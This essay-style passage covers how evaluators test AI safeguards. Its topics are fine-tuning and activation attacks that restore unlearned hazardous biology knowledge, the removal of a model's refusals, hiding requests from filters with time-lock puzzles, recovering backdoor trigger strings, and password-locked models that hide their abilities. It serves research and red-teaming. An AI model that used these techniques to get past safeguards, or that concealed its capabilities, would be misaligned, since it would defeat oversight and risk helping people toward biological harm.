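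## Do attacks on weights and activations predict attacks by prompt?

Tampering with a model's activations or weights alters the model itself, whereas switching off a product's filters does not. Customers of a closed product can't tamper with the model this way. Evaluators do it because it takes much less effort than searching for the right prompt, and because they hope that a model that withstands these attacks will also withstand attacks by prompt.

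### Why activations and weights are easier to search

An attacker with access to a model's internals can make tiny changes to its activations or its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a prompt's tokens), which she can't do with words. She can therefore follow the gradient in small steps, as attackers of image classifiers do. Fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way. In a comparison by Che and colleagues, the prompt attack GCG ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times to build an attack, while no fine-tuning attack took more than 50 training steps.

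An attacker who can choose any embeddings can reproduce every prompt of the same length, so her best attack is at least as strong as the best of those prompts. In practice, researchers usually limit how far the embeddings may move, as Che and colleagues did, and the limit may exclude some real prompts. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee, because no change to the weights corresponds to a given prompt. Only experiments can show whether fine-tuning attacks work at least as well as prompts.

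The idea of giving the attacker extra power goes back to 2019 posts by the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considers a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Testers could not write an input that triggers the bad behaviour, but the model might receive one after release, once somebody published the factors.

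Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe such an input without producing it. Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input and quotes Christiano's two conditions. The adversary should be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model would misbehave, if one exists, and a good model should be able to behave well on all pseudo-inputs. For example, "an input that contains the factors" is a fair description, but "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because every model would fail that test.

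Hubinger also proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true:

risk from a situation ≈ chance that it arises in use × chance that the model then misbehaves.

Latent adversarial training applies this idea by letting an adversary edit a model's activations. If a model misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, for example, the adversary can trigger the behavior without knowing the factors by finding and activating the model's internal representation of having seen them. Researchers then train the model to behave well despite such edits. They have to restrict the edits, because an adversary who could freely edit activations in the last layers could make any model write anything. Che and colleagues cite several 2024 papers in which this method made models more resistant to kinds of attack not used in the training. Their own paper uses tampering to test models rather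 than train them.

### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

Most of Che and colleagues' experiments concern unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

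A model can also fail this test because the unlearning has ruined it, so they gave each model an unlearning score:

score = (drop in hazardous-biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original accuracy − 25%).

The best method, representation rerouting, scrambles the model's internal processing of the forbidden topic. It cut biology accuracy from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so it scored (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

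Five attacks used prompts. Two were gradient searches, one searched for natural-looking text, one used another language model to propose and revise the wording, and one was written by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two edited its embeddings or activations, and one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. The other three fine-tuned it, one on Wikipedia articles and two on biology papers. Of those two, one trained all the weights and the other trained only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. Every attack had to work unchanged on all the questions, which made it harder for an attack to supply particular answers.

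Against representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Across the best version of each of the eight methods, prompt attacks reached between 27% and 39%, while tampering attacks reached between 57% and 71% on seven. Tampering reached only 36% on the eighth, but that model could barely write fluent text.

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then supplied attacks that their coauthors did not know about, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65. The results show that fine-tuning over-estimates a model's vulnerability, although one line of the paper describes it as a way to over-estimate robustness.

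The pattern also failed on the original Llama model, which was not one of the 65. The best prompt raised its accuracy from 70% to 75%, and the best tampering attack only to 71%. In a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight of nine models. The exception was one whose makers had trained it to comply with everything. Both exceptions make sense if fine-tuning works mainly by undoing suppression, because these two models had little or no suppression to undo.

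### Predicting an attack and setting a limit on it

Other attacks were better predictors than those that gave the safest upper limit. The success of deleting weights and of fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles correlated with the success of prompt attacks, including the institute's. So did the success of editing embeddings and activations, but only for the five original prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers usually did better than prompts, but its success varied across models differently from theirs.

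This difference also appeared when Che and colleagues looked for the main patterns of variation, or principal components, in a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each attack. The first component separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. The first three components explained 89% of the variation, so three numbers per model are enough to roughly reconstruct how it fared against all 11 attacks. That percentage is high partly because results for the five prompt attacks were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so their columns held much the same information.

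Che and colleagues then used the results of other attacks to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would achieve on a model. They tested each prediction on models from a held-out unlearning method. Allowing tampering attacks among the four attacks used as predictors raised r from 0.77 to 0.83. The appendix reports the gains in R², the share of variation explained, so these figures may be R² values. Tampering results did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack.

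Some of the gain may come from selection. Each figure is for the best set of four predictors, and there are 495 possible sets among all 12 attacks, including the institute's, but only 15 among the six prompt attacks. The larger pool contains every set in the smaller one, so its best set could not have done worse. But Che and colleagues argue that their test understates the value of tampering, because the prompt attacks they held out closely resembled the ones they kept. A new kind of prompt attack would be harder to predict from old ones.

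The 65 models also provide fewer than 65 independent tests of the rule. All come from one base model with eight billion parameters, and most are snapshots from eight training runs, so snapshots from the same run don't count as separate tests.

Stronger prompt attacks may outperform fine-tuning attacks more often. In the jailbreak experiment, Che and colleagues also used Cascade, a commercial attack that converses with the model over several turns. Fine-tuning results correlated with Cascade's success but did not usually exceed it. An evaluator who treated them as an upper limit would have underestimated a method that real attackers could imitate. Tampering results on WMDP-Bio also did little to predict how the models did on the institute's separate biology test.

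### A safety margin or a false alarm

Suppose a company applies representation rerouting to a closed model and gets the same results. It could take the 66% as a warning that the model still has the knowledge and somebody may eventually find a prompt that reaches it. Or it could treat the figure as a false alarm, since customers can't fine-tune the model and the best of five prompt attacks gained two points.

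Some evidence supports the first reading. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on Zephyr-7B, another small open model. After unlearning by a method called RMU, the model's biology accuracy was 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five harmless examples raised this to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. An improved version of GCG reached nearly 55% with a prompt alone, whereas the best prompt that Che and colleagues found against RMU, on their Llama model, reached only 34%. An evaluator who dismissed the fine-tuning result because ordinary prompts had failed would have been wrong about Zephyr.

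However, this depends on how the model gives its answers. The improved GCG prompt scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the letter, A to D, to which the model gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they had the model write out its answer. Someone trying to build a weapon needs written answers, so the prompt may have recovered much less than the first score suggests.

A limit can also be correct without being useful. The company already knows that its model scored 70% before unlearning, and could assume that an attacker will restore that score. For the best version from each method, 70% was also higher than every prompt result, so the company could have set a correct limit without any fine-tuning. Tampering brought most of these models back to between 57% and 71%, so it added little to that assumption. Tampering also ranked the methods differently than prompts did. Gradient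 difference, one of the eight methods, did best against prompts, at 27%, but its score after tampering was the second highest, at 67%.

Tampering is therefore most informative when it fails. If skilled testers can't recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the model in many ways, and the model still works well on other subjects, prompts are unlikely to recover it. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning may avoid the jailbreak tax, which is another reason to expect jailbreak prompts to fail where fine-tuning has failed.

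A successful tampering experiment shows how the model behaves after its weights are changed. It doesn't measure the chance that a prompt will have the same effect, which Hubinger's formula also includes. Our tester should run the fine-tuning attacks early, since they take few of her 200 hours, and treat success as a reason to search harder for prompts. She shouldn't report the 66% as the rate at which customers could get hazardous answers.

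### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach it?

The warning would be unfounded if the model had learned the knowledge from fine-tuning. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers and then asked biology questions, so the model might have learned some of the answers during the attack.

Feng and colleagues show that this kind of mistake can happen. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before anyone wrote the test's questions about invented authors, so it could not have known the answers. When they fine-tuned it on questions about some of the authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors. The model had probably picked up patterns in how the correct options were written. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might conclude that it still remembered the authors.

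They argue that optimised prompts can also carry information. Choosing among four answers takes two bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode those answers. But Łucki and colleagues built their prompt using fewer than ten questions, so the search had no direct way to encode the answers to the rest.

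Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the whole test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to build a prompt on that model. This prompt raised the original small model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have conveyed some of the memorised answers or helped the original model use information it had already learned. Comparing it with a prompt built on the original model would help to separate these explanations.

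For hazardous biology, the evidence mostly suggests that attacks reveal knowledge the models already had rather than teach it to them. One attack in Che and colleagues' paper took a single training step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers, and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The models can't have learned that much biology in one step. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 training steps on Wikipedia articles returned models treated with established unlearning methods to their original scores. The articles were not in multiple-choice form, so the models can't have learned from them how to spot correct options either.

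Other papers support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on hazardous biology also brought back forgotten knowledge of cyberattacks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on text that left out the forgotten facts. Sentences in the same format restored the facts even though they were about different people or things, which sentences about the same people or things in a different format failed to do. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), which studied networks that had learned logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost straight back along the path they had taken during erasure.

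An evaluator can estimate how much her fine-tuning taught an unlearned model by giving the same fine-tuning to a comparable model that never learned the material. If the unlearned model goes from 26% to 66%, and the comparison model goes from 25% to 35%, then roughly ten of the 40 points come from teaching. She would still not know whether any prompt could recover the other 30.

### When attackers can tamper too

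Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it matters much less whether fine-tuning attacks predict prompt attacks or teach the model new knowledge, because attackers can fine-tune the model to teach it that knowledge themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

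They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. Evaluators who tested only the unmodified model would have learned almost nothing about what an attacker could get from it.

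A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for concern, called High capability, if it can, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a helpful-only version of o3, an OpenAI model below that threshold. The fine-tuned model did one point better on one of four biology tests and worse on the others. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and no version could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area.

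A better search might have found a worse result than the one Wallace and colleagues call "worst-case". They acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. However, their comparison with other open models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, because they did not fine-tune the other models.

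*TamperBench* extends the evidence on tampering to more models. It ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. It counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, one attack made a model comply with harmful requests but reduced its general accuracy from 59% to 18%. With the limit, every model still reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

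Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning attacks in a preliminary test. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples scored 0.93 against Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 against the version with eight billion. These experiments did not include prompt attacks, so they can't show whether the success of fine-tuning is also an upper limit on the success of prompt attacks for larger models.

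If nearly every model fails under a strong enough tampering attack, evaluators of closed products may learn more from weaker attacks. *TamperBench* also includes a mild attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against it, a well-tuned defence lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, no version of the defences compared kept the score below 0.82, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have missed the defence's effect. In Che and colleagues' experiments, mild tampering was also the best predictor of how well the UK institute's prompts worked. The amount of tampering a model can withstand may therefore be a better guide to its resistance to prompts than whether it eventually fails.

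## What can be borrowed from cryptography and software testing?

Like AI evaluators, cryptographers give attackers powers that few real attackers have, and they often attack weakened versions of the ciphers they study. They have done so for much longer, and they can often work out what a result on one version means for another. Evaluators can copy some of this, but they have no agreed scale of weakness, which is what makes attacks on weakened ciphers so informative.

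### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that an army should lose nothing if the enemy captured the cipher's design. Only the key should have to stay secret, and the people using it should be able to change it easily. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, restated this in the 1940s by saying that analysts should assume the enemy knows the system.

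The reasons are mostly practical. Many people share one design, so a leak of the design harms all of them, and replacing it may take years. A leaked key harms one user, who can replace it in seconds. An open design also lets outsiders look for weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

### Stronger and weaker attackers

Whether a cipher is secure depends on what the attacker can do, so cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key. The chosen-plaintext game (a plaintext is an unencrypted message) goes as follows:

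1. The challenger picks a random key.
2. The attacker sends any messages she likes and receives their encryptions.
3. She sends two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. She may ask for more encryptions, including those of the same two messages.
5. She guesses which message the challenger chose.

She can be right half the time by luck, so her advantage measures how far she beats a coin toss:

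advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1.

An attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. A scheme is secure in this game if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a tiny advantage. This standard is demanding enough to rule out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because the attacker can ask for both messages to be encrypted again in step 4 and see which result matches.

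In the chosen-ciphertext game, she can also send any encrypted text except the one from step 3 and receive its decryption.

A scheme that is secure in the chosen-ciphertext game is also secure in the chosen-plaintext game, because any chosen-plaintext attacker can play the chosen-ciphertext game without requesting a decryption and have the same advantage. So if no attacker can get an advantage above 0.001 when allowed to request decryptions, no attacker can exceed that limit when decryptions are unavailable.

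The reverse is false, because some schemes that are secure in the chosen-plaintext game can be broken by an attacker who can request decryptions. These schemes combine the message with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message. Suppose the two messages are 0000 and 1111. The attacker flips the last bit of the encrypted text she received in step 3 and asks for the decryption of the altered text, which the rules allow. She gets back 0001 if the message was 0000 and 1110 if it was 1111, so she always guesses correctly.

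An evaluator who shows her testers live filter scores relies on the same reasoning. If the best possible attacker fails with the scores, they would also fail without them. But real testers are less capable and may use the extra access badly, as the designers of image defences did with misleading gradients.

### What a proof covers

A security proof covers every attacker within the stated limits, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet, while a red team tries a few methods for a few weeks.

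Most such proofs are reductions. The cryptographer supposes that an attacker could win the game against the scheme, then shows how to use that attacker as part of a program that solves a problem believed to be too hard to solve. If the problem is too hard to solve, no such attacker exists.

The earlier argument about filters that only block has the same form. If nobody could break the bare model, nobody could break the filtered product. The reduction is valid, but its premise is false for most products because people often jailbreak bare models.

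Cryptography also depends on failed attacks at some point. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) separates the high-level constructions around a cipher, many of which have proofs, from the cipher itself, which people trust because thousands of hours of attacks have mostly failed. Proofs can also be wrong or too narrow. Aumasson asked language models to check the security proofs in papers from a leading 2026 conference, and they found problems in most of them. VSH, a hash function (a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file), has a proof of one security property but turned out to lack another.

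Surviving attacks is also imperfect evidence of security. HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model then took about 60 hours to find an attack that cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet; these weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics.

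### Breaking a cipher with fewer rounds

AES, the most widely used block cipher, encrypts a block of 128 bits by repeating nearly identical rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shuffles and mixes the bytes, and combines the result with part of the key. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds.

Analysts have little hope of breaking all ten rounds of AES-128, so they attack versions with fewer rounds. They count a version as broken if any method, even an impractical one, is faster than trying all 2^128 keys. The security margin is the number of rounds between the longest version they can break and the full cipher.

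The best published attacks on AES-128 break seven of its ten rounds, leaving a margin of three. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026) reports that the attacks reaching the most rounds break nine of 12 for AES-192 and nine of 14 for AES-256.

Derbez, Fouque and Jean set the previous record for seven rounds of AES in their 2013 paper *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. Their attack guesses nine bytes of key material, uses each guess to strip away the outer rounds, and looks up what remains in a huge precomputed table. It needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts and work equal to about 2^99 encryptions.

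In July 2026, Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* reduced the work of attacking 7-round AES to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how it is counted. The two had earlier led the tests of 12 language-model defences. Claude Mythos Preview found the new method, which replaces each table entry with a fingerprint that stays the same for all 256 values of one key byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte before the lookup. A day after Anthropic announced the result, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which presents another way to cut the time and memory of the 2013 attack.

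Neither result reaches an eighth round. An attack from 2010 broke seven rounds with 2^116 work, and analysts have since cut that work by a factor of tens of millions without breaking another round. This is fairly good evidence that the security margin is real.

The number of rounds is a useful scale because an attack on a longer version of a cipher generally gives an attack on a shorter one. Suppose an analyst can break eight rounds and wants to break seven. She can apply an eighth round, with a key she chooses, to the outputs of the seven-round cipher and run her attack on the result. The argument isn't exact for AES, because its round keys all come from one key and its last round is slightly different, but it explains why analysts treat a shortened cipher as roughly a relaxation of the full one.

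A margin can still shrink suddenly. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. Anthropic reports that Mythos found an attack on the same 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still unbroken.

### Testing an attack nobody can run

Nobody can carry out 2^89 encryptions, so Nasr and Carlini had to check their AES attack on further modified systems. They ran it from start to finish on a toy version with the same structure and a 24-bit key. The attack's table alone took 2^36 units of space, far more than the 2^24 steps needed to try every key. The test could therefore show that the parts of the attack work together, but not that the attack takes less work than trying every key.

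They also tested seven-round AES at full size and recovered 50 keys out of 50, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). But they skipped the two steps that take more computation than anyone can perform. Instead, they supplied the one table entry that should match and the rare pair of plaintexts, which a real attacker would have to find. To check the attack's speed, they timed its main operations separately and scaled up the results.

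In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) still doubts how real the speedup is, because the figure comes from an analysis on paper that may not hold up once someone works out every detail. He has no such doubt about the HAWK attack, because it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had published as a challenge.

AI developers could publish such challenges too. A fixed series of weakened safeguards, with thresholds loosened by stated amounts, would let different teams compare their attacks over several years. *CryptanalysisBench* (Dunkelman, Ronen and Tramèr, 2026) does something similar for AI systems that attack ciphers. Its 191 tasks include ciphers with no known practical break, both at full strength and in scaled-down versions.

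### Why AI safeguards have no rounds

A developer can weaken a safeguard pipeline in many ways, such as raising a threshold, removing a filter or allowing more attempts, but none of these works like removing a round from a cipher. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 may let through almost nothing more on one filter and much more on another. Removing a filter leaves a different kind of system, whereas AES reduced to seven rounds is still recognisably AES. A tester who breaks a three-layer pipeline with one layer removed therefore can't conclude that the full pipeline has a margin of one layer.

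Weakening a pipeline may also change which attacks work best, as it did in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. The best attack on a cipher can change with the attacker's powers too, but cryptographers can sometimes calculate by how much.

Sun and colleagues did this for attackers who can't choose the plaintexts and see only random ones. Many attacks need pairs of plaintexts that differ in particular ways, and an attacker who can't choose her plaintexts has to wait for such pairs to turn up. If an attack needs 2^c chosen plaintexts, and 2^δ differences would suit it, then with random plaintexts it needs about 2^k, where

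k = c + (128 − max(c, δ)) / 2.

For one attack on seven-round AES-128, c is 104.9 and δ is 64, so k is about 116.5. The weaker attacker needs roughly 3,000 times as much data. An AI evaluator has no comparable formula. If her testers take 10 hours to break a copy that shows them its scores, nobody can calculate how long they would have needed without the scores.

Ciphers also stay the same. AES has not changed since the US government adopted it in 2001, so every failed attack since then is evidence that the version in use today is secure. A developer who updates a chatbot every few weeks has to discount earlier failed attacks, because an update may have introduced a new weakness.

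AI safeguards also have nothing that clearly corresponds to the key. Kerckhoffs let the defender keep the key secret, and the attacker in both games doesn't have it. A white-box tester of a chatbot sees everything, so the defender has to rely entirely on the difficulty of finding inputs that get past the safeguards. White-box testing is therefore harsher than Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

### Should secrecy, rate limits and bans count?

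Tests in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle ignore some protections that work in practice. A bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with unlimited guesses would soon find it. If the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, the thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing a random PIN. A tester who ignored that limit would conclude that PINs are worthless.

Secrecy about a chatbot's defenses and limits on its users can matter just as much. In the earlier example, hiding which of two classifiers had blocked a message made the attacker's search about 500 times as long. If the company also bans accounts after 50 blocked messages, that search becomes very difficult, and a risk estimate that leaves out these measures will be too high.

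The case against counting these protections is that they may all fail at once. If an employee reveals how a filter works, every attacker can use the information, and the company can't replace the filter as quickly as a user replaces a key. Query limits do little against someone who prepares the attack elsewhere, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their stand-in pipeline, and bans barely hinder someone who copies a published universal jailbreak that works the first time. Developers who rely on secrecy may also be slower to fix the weakness it hides.

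Cryptographers avoid much of this dispute by reporting separately how much computing, how much memory, and how many plaintexts an attack needs. Readers can then see that the amount of data it needs is enough to make the seven-round attack on AES impractical. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* estimates that sending 2^105 blocks at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

AI evaluators should do the same. A report might state that an attack took 40 hours of skilled work and 3,000 queries to the product, and that the testers had a description of the filters. A developer who strictly limits queries could then argue that outsiders would struggle to repeat the attack, but she couldn't argue this if it had taken only three queries.

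Secrecy deserves less credit than query limits, because a single leak can end it permanently. It can justify a lower estimate of next month's risk, but it is a poor basis for claiming that no practical attack exists.

### Removing checks from a program

Software testers have a good way to tell whether a flaw in a modified program also exists in the original. In fuzzing, a tester runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzers often get stuck at a check that such inputs almost never pass. For example, if a program accepts only files that begin with a particular four bytes, a random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing.

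T-Fuzz, a tool that Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer presented in 2018, removes these checks. When the fuzzer stops reaching new parts of the program, T-Fuzz finds the checks that are blocking it, disables them in a copy, and fuzzes the copy. For each crash, it then lists the conditions that an input would have to meet to reach the same point in the original. A program called a solver searches for an input that meets them all.

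Suppose the program also rejects any file whose stated length is above 64, and that a later step crashes if the length is above 100. With both checks disabled, the copy crashes on a file with a stated length of 120. The crash is a false alarm, because no length can be both at most 64 and above 100. If the programmer had forgotten the length check, the solver would only have to put the right four bytes at the start of the file, and the original would crash too.

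T-Fuzz found bugs in 166 programs from a US government hacking contest, while AFL, a standard fuzzer, found bugs in 105. Driller, which uses a solver to get past a program's checks instead of removing them as T-Fuzz does, found bugs in 121.

The input that crashed the copy usually fails on the original because it still has the wrong first four bytes, so T-Fuzz searches for a related input that works. An evaluator should likewise try to repair a jailbreak that fails on the product before she calls it a false alarm. For software, a solver can sometimes prove that no input would cause the crash in the same way. She has no solver for language, so a working version of the jailbreak may still exist even if her repairs fail.

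Peng and colleagues also tried to remove only checks that sort inputs, such as the test of the first four bytes, and to leave those that prevent crashes, such as the limit on length. Most AI safeguards resemble the limit on length because they exist to stop the harm the tester is looking for. Removing them should therefore produce many more false alarms than removing something that only slows the tester down, such as a cap on messages per hour.

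### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) uses standard cryptographic assumptions to show that filters outside an AI model face severe computational barriers, whether they check prompts or answers. The proofs concern filters with less computing power than the model they guard.

For prompts, the argument uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow for anyone to solve. In a typical puzzle, the solver squares a number millions of times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large number. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. If a filter can run a million steps and the model can run 100 million, the model can solve a ten-million-step puzzle that the filter can't.

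An attacker could put a harmful request inside such a puzzle and encode the puzzle in an ordinary-looking message, for example through the choice between words with similar meanings. Those choices look random to anyone without the solution. Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some models, no filter with less than a certain amount of computing power can tell such messages from harmless ones. Training the filter on more jailbreaks wouldn't help, because the proof covers every filter below that limit.

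This goes further than the earlier point that some successful string must exist among so many, because here the attacker can easily construct one. But the proof requires a model that finds the puzzle, solves it and acts on the request, and nobody has shown that an ordinary chatbot would do this. A tester therefore can't use the proof to estimate how many hours she would need to get past a particular product's filters.

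Simpler disguises, such as the ciphers in many of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues studied, are a better guide to current products, and filters often catch them. Unlike the puzzles in the proof, an ordinary cipher produces text that looks strange, so a filter can block it without understanding it.

The result also doesn't rule out every defence, since it applies to filters that treat the model as a black box. A monitor that reads the model's activations might detect the request once the model has worked it out, and a filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle itself. Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgment.

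Disguised requests that the model can interpret but the filter cannot are a promising target for a tester. She can use the filters-off copy to find disguises that the model can interpret, then send the same messages to the filter alone and keep those it passes. She should repeat this whenever the developer installs a stronger model behind the same filters, because the new model may interpret disguised requests that the old one could not, even if the filters score every message as before.

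## How can evaluators measure what their search misses?

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a flaw that was there. An evaluator can check this by planting a flaw in a copy of the system and running the same search on the copy.

### A picture that is certain to fool the classifier

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised such a test for the attacks that designers of defended image classifiers run on their own work. It builds a new classifier around each picture:

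1. Make many altered copies of the picture, some well within the limit on changes and at least one exactly at the limit.
2. Run the original and the copies through every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the copies at the limit from all the other pictures. If it can't do so perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the designers' attack on the resulting classifier.

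Each copy at the limit now gets a different label from the original picture, so at least one successful attack must exist. The other layers stay the same, so anything in them that hindered the attack before, such as hidden gradients, should still hinder it. A random search also gets about as many guesses as the attack takes steps. If the random search does nearly as well, the planted flaw is too easy to find.

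Zimmermann and colleagues tested the published evaluations of 13 defences and required each attack to find at least 95% of the planted flaws. Eleven evaluations failed. In the worst case, the attack found 4%, because a bug let part of the classifier keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the bug and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, it found every planted flaw. It also reduced the real defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

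Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. An attack that ignores the detector might still find a planted flaw, so attacks on these defences had to pass two versions of the test, one that required them to avoid the detector and one that required them to trigger it. One published attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

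The test also failed to catch two flawed evaluations. It missed the first because the planted flaw was so easy to find that random guessing found it more than 75% of the time. In the second, the designers had aimed an otherwise sound attack at the wrong label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test missed this problem because its new classifier makes no mistakes on the original pictures.

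Four improved attacks failed the test but still broke the real defences. A search that fails the test does miss some flaws, but a defence's natural flaws may be easier to find. Because all 13 defences were breakable, the experiment can't show how often a good evaluation of a strong defence would fail the test.

### Planted flaws in language models

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used brute force to guarantee that a successful input existed. For example, a model nearly always writes "Obama" after the word "Barack", but it might write a closing bracket if the right text came before "Barack". They tried up to a million short texts in front of each prompt and picked out very rare outputs. Then they checked whether two published attacks could find any text that produced the same outputs.

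The better attack, ARCA, solved 11.1% of the test cases, and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The same attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with some safety training. Because the test cases used GPT-2, an older model that is easier to attack, the low success rate on Vicuna was probably due to weak attacks rather than Vicuna's robustness. Carlini and colleagues predicted that better attacks would succeed, and GCG, which appeared a month later, did work on Vicuna.

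A planted flaw can also be a secret string that unlocks harmful answers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests unless a particular string, different for each copy, followed the request. Twelve teams submitted their best guesses at the strings, and another model scored how harmful the answers became. On a scale where no string scores 0% and the planted strings score 100%, the best team reached 91%, the second 84%, and five teams less than 25%. A detection rate therefore describes one team and its methods, so our tester can't use another team's rate.

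One team recovered one of the planted strings exactly. On the same model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. Evaluators should therefore count any attack that works, including ones they didn't plant.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write good code when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

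Fine-tuning was less reliable when Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples and could only reward correct answers. It did worst when the weaker model was so poor that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The experiment provides little evidence about prompts, because the researchers made no special effort to protect the locks against jailbreaks.

### How much an empty search should reassure

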